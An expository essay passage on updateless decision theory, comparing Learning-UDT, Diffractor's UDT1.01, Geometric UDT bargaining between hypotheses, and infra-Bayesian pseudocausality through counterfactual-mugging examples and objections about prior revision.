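This condition fails when Omega tosses the coin once and asks for payment every week forever. Under P₀ the agent should pay every week, and under P₁ it should refuse every week, so no agent can satisfy both. If Omega stopped asking after a year, the conflict would end and the condition would hold. It also holds if Omega tosses a new coin each week. For any fixed n, the agent should pay on every toss after the nth under Pₙ, and an agent that always pays does so. So Learning-UDT permits links between branches, provided that no old observation stays relevant to the agent's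 choices forever.

Demski leaves open whether a prior can meet this condition and still be broad enough for an agent to learn what kind of world it is in. He thinks Diffractor has made at least some progress on this question.

### A budget for influence

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* keeps the prior fixed and restricts the environments. The earlier limit on how often an agent defers to its past self relies on the assumption that each act shifts the probability of an event by an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Diffractor calls this assumption local affineness and calls the size of the shift the act's influence on the event.

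The assumption that the environment is locally affine excludes the worst tyrants. Suppose an environment rewards the agent at the start if its policy matches a certain list of instructions exactly, and punishes it otherwise. Breaking one instruction then turns the reward into a punishment only if the agent follows all the others. The effect of each act depends on the rest of the policy, so the environment isn't locally affine.

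The assumption allows, for example, that Omega may award a single prize of $1 million on heads, and that each weekly payment the agent would have made on tails raises the chance of the award by some fixed amount. With a fair coin, a payment is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 1/10,000, because a smaller increase adds less than $100 to what the agent can expect on heads. The increases can't add up to more than one, so the agent makes fewer than 10,000 payments, however long Omega keeps asking.

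But the same does not follow if Omega offers a separate $10,000 for each week, as in Demski's story. Each prize then depends on only one payment, so no single event receives more than its share of influence. The number of events is unlimited, so limiting the influence of each one does not stop the agent from paying forever, each time for the sake of a different event.

Diffractor also suggests a standard for outgrowing foolish early commitments. Let m(h) be the influence that the agent's act at history h has on some fixed event, and let P(h) be the probability of reaching h. If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the successive histories the agent reaches, the standard requires

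(1/n) · Σ_{i≤n} m(h_i) / P(h_i) → 0

By the earlier rule of thumb, the agent defers to its past self when m(h)/P(h) is above one. If the average ratio tends to zero, so does the share of occasions on which the agent defers for the sake of that event. Local affineness doesn't guarantee this on every path, and the agent may go on deferring at a high rate in histories to which its prior assigns very low probability.

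Local affineness also doesn't let the agent choose its acts one at a time. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent can stay away from a monster and get 0.5, or attack and get 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent attacks. The agent's expected utility is

0.5 · (1 − p) + p · (1 − p)

which is highest, at 0.5625, when p is 1/4. Whether the agent should attack more often depends on how often it attacks already. Diffractor therefore settles for an agent that keeps making small improvements to its policy, which may end at a policy that no small change would improve but that isn't the best one overall.

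When an act affects another branch, Diffractor wants the agent to use the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. That self knows as much as possible without having ruled out the other branch. Its beliefs correspond to the odds at the last shared history in the formula for linked branches. Past selves also have limited authority, so the agent may break a promise if the stakes in its own branch turn out far higher than it expected when it made the promise.

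An agent can't plan for some information, such as the result of a long calculation that changes how it thinks its actions affect the world. Diffractor sees this as a reason to leave some decisions until later. How to combine delayed decisions with promises to past selves is still unsettled. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but the published sequence has five.

### Letting the branches bargain

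Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that the branches might bargain with one another. Demski illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and will receive five requests for $100, all because of the same toss. He supposes that the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
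| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. The product comes from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Demski assumes here that both branches would get nothing without an agreement.

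At even odds, maximising the product of two amounts is equivalent to maximising their expected logarithm. The agent therefore stops because it is running short of money, as the earlier agent with logarithmic utility did, even though its behaviour looks like learning.

The assumption about what happens without an agreement also matters. If the agent would then keep its $500 in either branch, every payment leaves the tails branch worse off, so that branch has no reason to agree to any. Demski acknowledges this and imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain in which each side gets something.

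His later proposal in *Geometric UDT* is more definite. It divides the prior into hypotheses and takes as its fallback the policy that an updating agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Π_i (E_i[U | π] − E_i[U | fallback])

where E_i is the expected utility under hypothesis i. No hypothesis may end up worse off than under the fallback.

In the earlier example of puppies and rainbows, an updateless AI made rainbows everywhere if both worlds mattered equally under each hypothesis. The fallback is to make whichever one the evidence shows people value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere would reduce the 90 to zero, so the AI can't do it. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, so the AI follows the fallback.

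The AI can still trade between the two hypotheses when the trade produces more value under both. Suppose it could make only 50 units' worth of puppies in puppy-world but 90 in rainbow-world, and only 50 units' worth of rainbows in rainbow-world but 90 in puppy-world. Following the evidence, by making puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world, is worth 50 under each hypothesis. Making rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world is worth 90 under each, so the AI does that.

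No other policy has higher expected utility under one hypothesis without having lower expected utility under another, so the chosen policy also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this a fair prior, as opposed to the agent's honest one. In the first puppy example, reducing the weight of the rainbow hypothesis from 50% to about 47.4% is enough to make following the evidence as good as any other policy. So Geometric UDT is still updateless, but its weights come from the bargain.

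The agent keeps to its fallback policy if departing from it would do worse under any hypothesis, however improbable. Suppose the prior is divided between Earth and Lizard World, where lizards reward agents that act like updating agents. The fallback policy is to refuse Omega, which earns the lizards' reward. Paying Omega would be worth $4,950 on Earth but would lose the reward in Lizard World, so the agent refuses. In the original example, where Lizard World had a prior weight of one in a million, the lizards had to offer about $4.95 billion to get this result, but here one cent is enough. However, lizards can't get the agent to accept a $100 loss on Earth, because that would be worse than the fallback under the Earth hypothesis.

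The result also depends on how we divide the prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the tails hypothesis vetoes even the first payment to Omega. If they belong to a single hypothesis about a fair coin, that hypothesis gains from every payment, so the agent pays forever. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability to make the solution less sensitive to the division, but the weighting wouldn't remove the vetoes.

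Demski also points out a problem that arises when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Any policy that harms neither gives both a gain of zero. The product of all the hypotheses' gains is then zero too, so the agent has no reason to choose a policy that benefits every other hypothesis over the fallback. He tentatively proposes finding a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, and bargaining only within it.

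### Acts at histories that never occur

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor, rules out some links between branches for a different reason. Its agents can be uncertain in ways that no single prior describes. They consider a set of possible environments and judge each policy by its expected utility in the worst of them.

This can represent a predictor. We include one environment for each prediction that Omega might make, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever does something that contradicts the prediction. An environment with a wrong prediction is then too generous to be the worst case. In counterfactual mugging, the values are:

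| Policy | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Refuse | infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays. But if it is certain that the coin will land heads, Omega never asks for the money, so nothing can contradict Omega's prediction. The policies of paying and refusing are then each worth $10,000 if Omega predicted payment and nothing if it predicted refusal. Both have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to adopt the policy of paying.

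Under the condition Kosoy and Diffractor call pseudocausality, what an agent would do at some history can affect what happens elsewhere only if that history has positive probability. More exactly, suppose a probability distribution over outcomes is possible under one policy. If a second policy agrees with the first at every history to which the distribution gives positive probability, the distribution must also be possible under the second policy.

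Pseudocausality removes the unlimited bill that an ordinary updateless agent would pay if it gave tails a probability of zero, but it doesn't help when the probability is small but nonzero. If the agent gives tails a probability of one in a million, a wrong prediction again has some chance of earning the infinite reward, and the agent will pay a bill of almost $10 billion.

Infra-Bayesian agents update, but for each environment they store the probability λ of reaching the present history and the expected utility b from all other histories. They value what happens from now on at λ times its expected utility, plus b. After tails, if Omega predicted payment, λ is 1/2 and b is $5,000, so paying is worth 1/2 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. The agent's earlier and later selves therefore agree, and it has no reason to bind itself. They agree because b still includes the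 expected utility from the heads branch, so updating in this way doesn't weaken old links.

A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thinks an agent should keep its prior for physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would keep paying Omega when the bet depends on an old coin toss, but would eventually stop paying when it depends on a digit of π. The reviewer believes that the relevant formal criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

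### Revisions an agent can see coming

All the proposals that change the agent's behaviour under a fixed prior face a common objection. Suppose that an agent with prior P has a rule for revising its prior, and knows what the rule would lead it to do after every history. Those acts make up a policy, ρ. If π* is the best policy under P, then

V_P(ρ) ≤ V_P(π*)

where V_P is expected utility under P. The agent can't expect to gain from the rule, and it expects to lose if the rule ever makes it act differently in a way that matters under P. So it has a reason to delete the rule.

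For example, the agent with a tenfold delay initially expects every week of paying Omega to be worth $4,950, ignoring the discount for later weeks, yet it knows that it will stop in week 10. It would pay someone to freeze its evaluation prior at P₀. A predictor might also reward only agents that would go on paying forever, and then the agent would miss the whole prize because it plans to stop.

One could keep the decision rule and choose a prior that limits the links, though Demski's imagined critic objected that reality may not limit them. Demski suggests that an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many specific links at once, so some versions of the theory might have this limit automatically.

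The objection has less force against awareness growth. An agent can't calculate the value of a policy that responds to ideas it hasn't had. Macé and colleagues would have the agent's more aware self choose the prior, and the agent may reasonably expect that choice to be better. They still give three reasons the agent might become closed-minded: open-mindedness may take too much computation, it may lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent now rejects, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict.

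Martín Soto, whose conversations with Demski contributed to the essay, thinks that no general theory can avoid the choice between learning and commitment. An agent may learn something that makes it act worse by its earlier standards, but if it never updates, it is stuck with its first prior. Before it knows anything about its environment, it can't tell which updates are safe. A rule such as "update only on which beliefs you endorse" doesn't help, since some predictor might punish agents for following it. Soto would rather study the priors people actually have and the environments they are likely to face.

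Demski replied that an agent can pay some of Omega's requests and refuse others. Soto accepted this but said that the agent still faces an equally stark choice on each request. Both are right. An agent that pays two of five requests wins two prizes on heads and saves $300 on tails, but no policy wins all five prizes and also saves money. Demski is also willing to assume that nobody punishes the chosen kind of update, as long as the resulting theory still gives sensible results when that assumption fails.

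Demski's main reply is that an agent can be unsure which prior it endorses. Suppose we knew exactly what people value and had to give an updateless AI a prior. We might want to give it our own, but we can't write ours down. Suppose we had narrowed it to two candidates, one of which would lead to what we would consider a catastrophe even if the AI gave the two equal weight. We would want the AI to find out which candidate was ours and drop the other completely. Demski thinks we are in the same position ourselves, since we are still working out which prior we endorse. The proof that revision can't help assumes that the prior P is the right standard, but an agent with this kind of doubt hasn't settled on a standard.

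One reader objected that ordinary updateless agents can already handle such doubts. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless AI will do the calculation and open the right one. If it has no time to calculate, it will leave both closed, because opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average. Demski agreed about cases like this. His worry is about candidates that assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false, like the rainbow hypothesis, which values rainbows everywhere. To drop the losing candidate in those cases, he needs a reason that doesn't come from the agent's original weights.

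It is also uncertain whether an updateless agent would keep its own decision rule. Researchers first studied this question with agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard. Martin Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that relies on proofs has difficulty trusting a successor that uses the same system. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their decision rules. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, sketches results that are a first step towards showing this.

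Results of this kind depend on their assumptions. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that a decision to bind one's successor may be correlated with different things than the successor's own decision. A person who programs an AI today probably thinks much as other people do, while the AI that acts a thousand years later, using a Jupiter-sized computer, may think more like other superintelligences. The programmer might then prefer a successor with a different decision rule. Demski answered that a proof would need to assume that outcomes depend only on the policy an agent carries out, and not on how the agent arrived at it. Even with that assumption, keeping its decision rule wouldn't show that an agent had a good prior, since an agent that obeys the lizards forever also keeps its rule.
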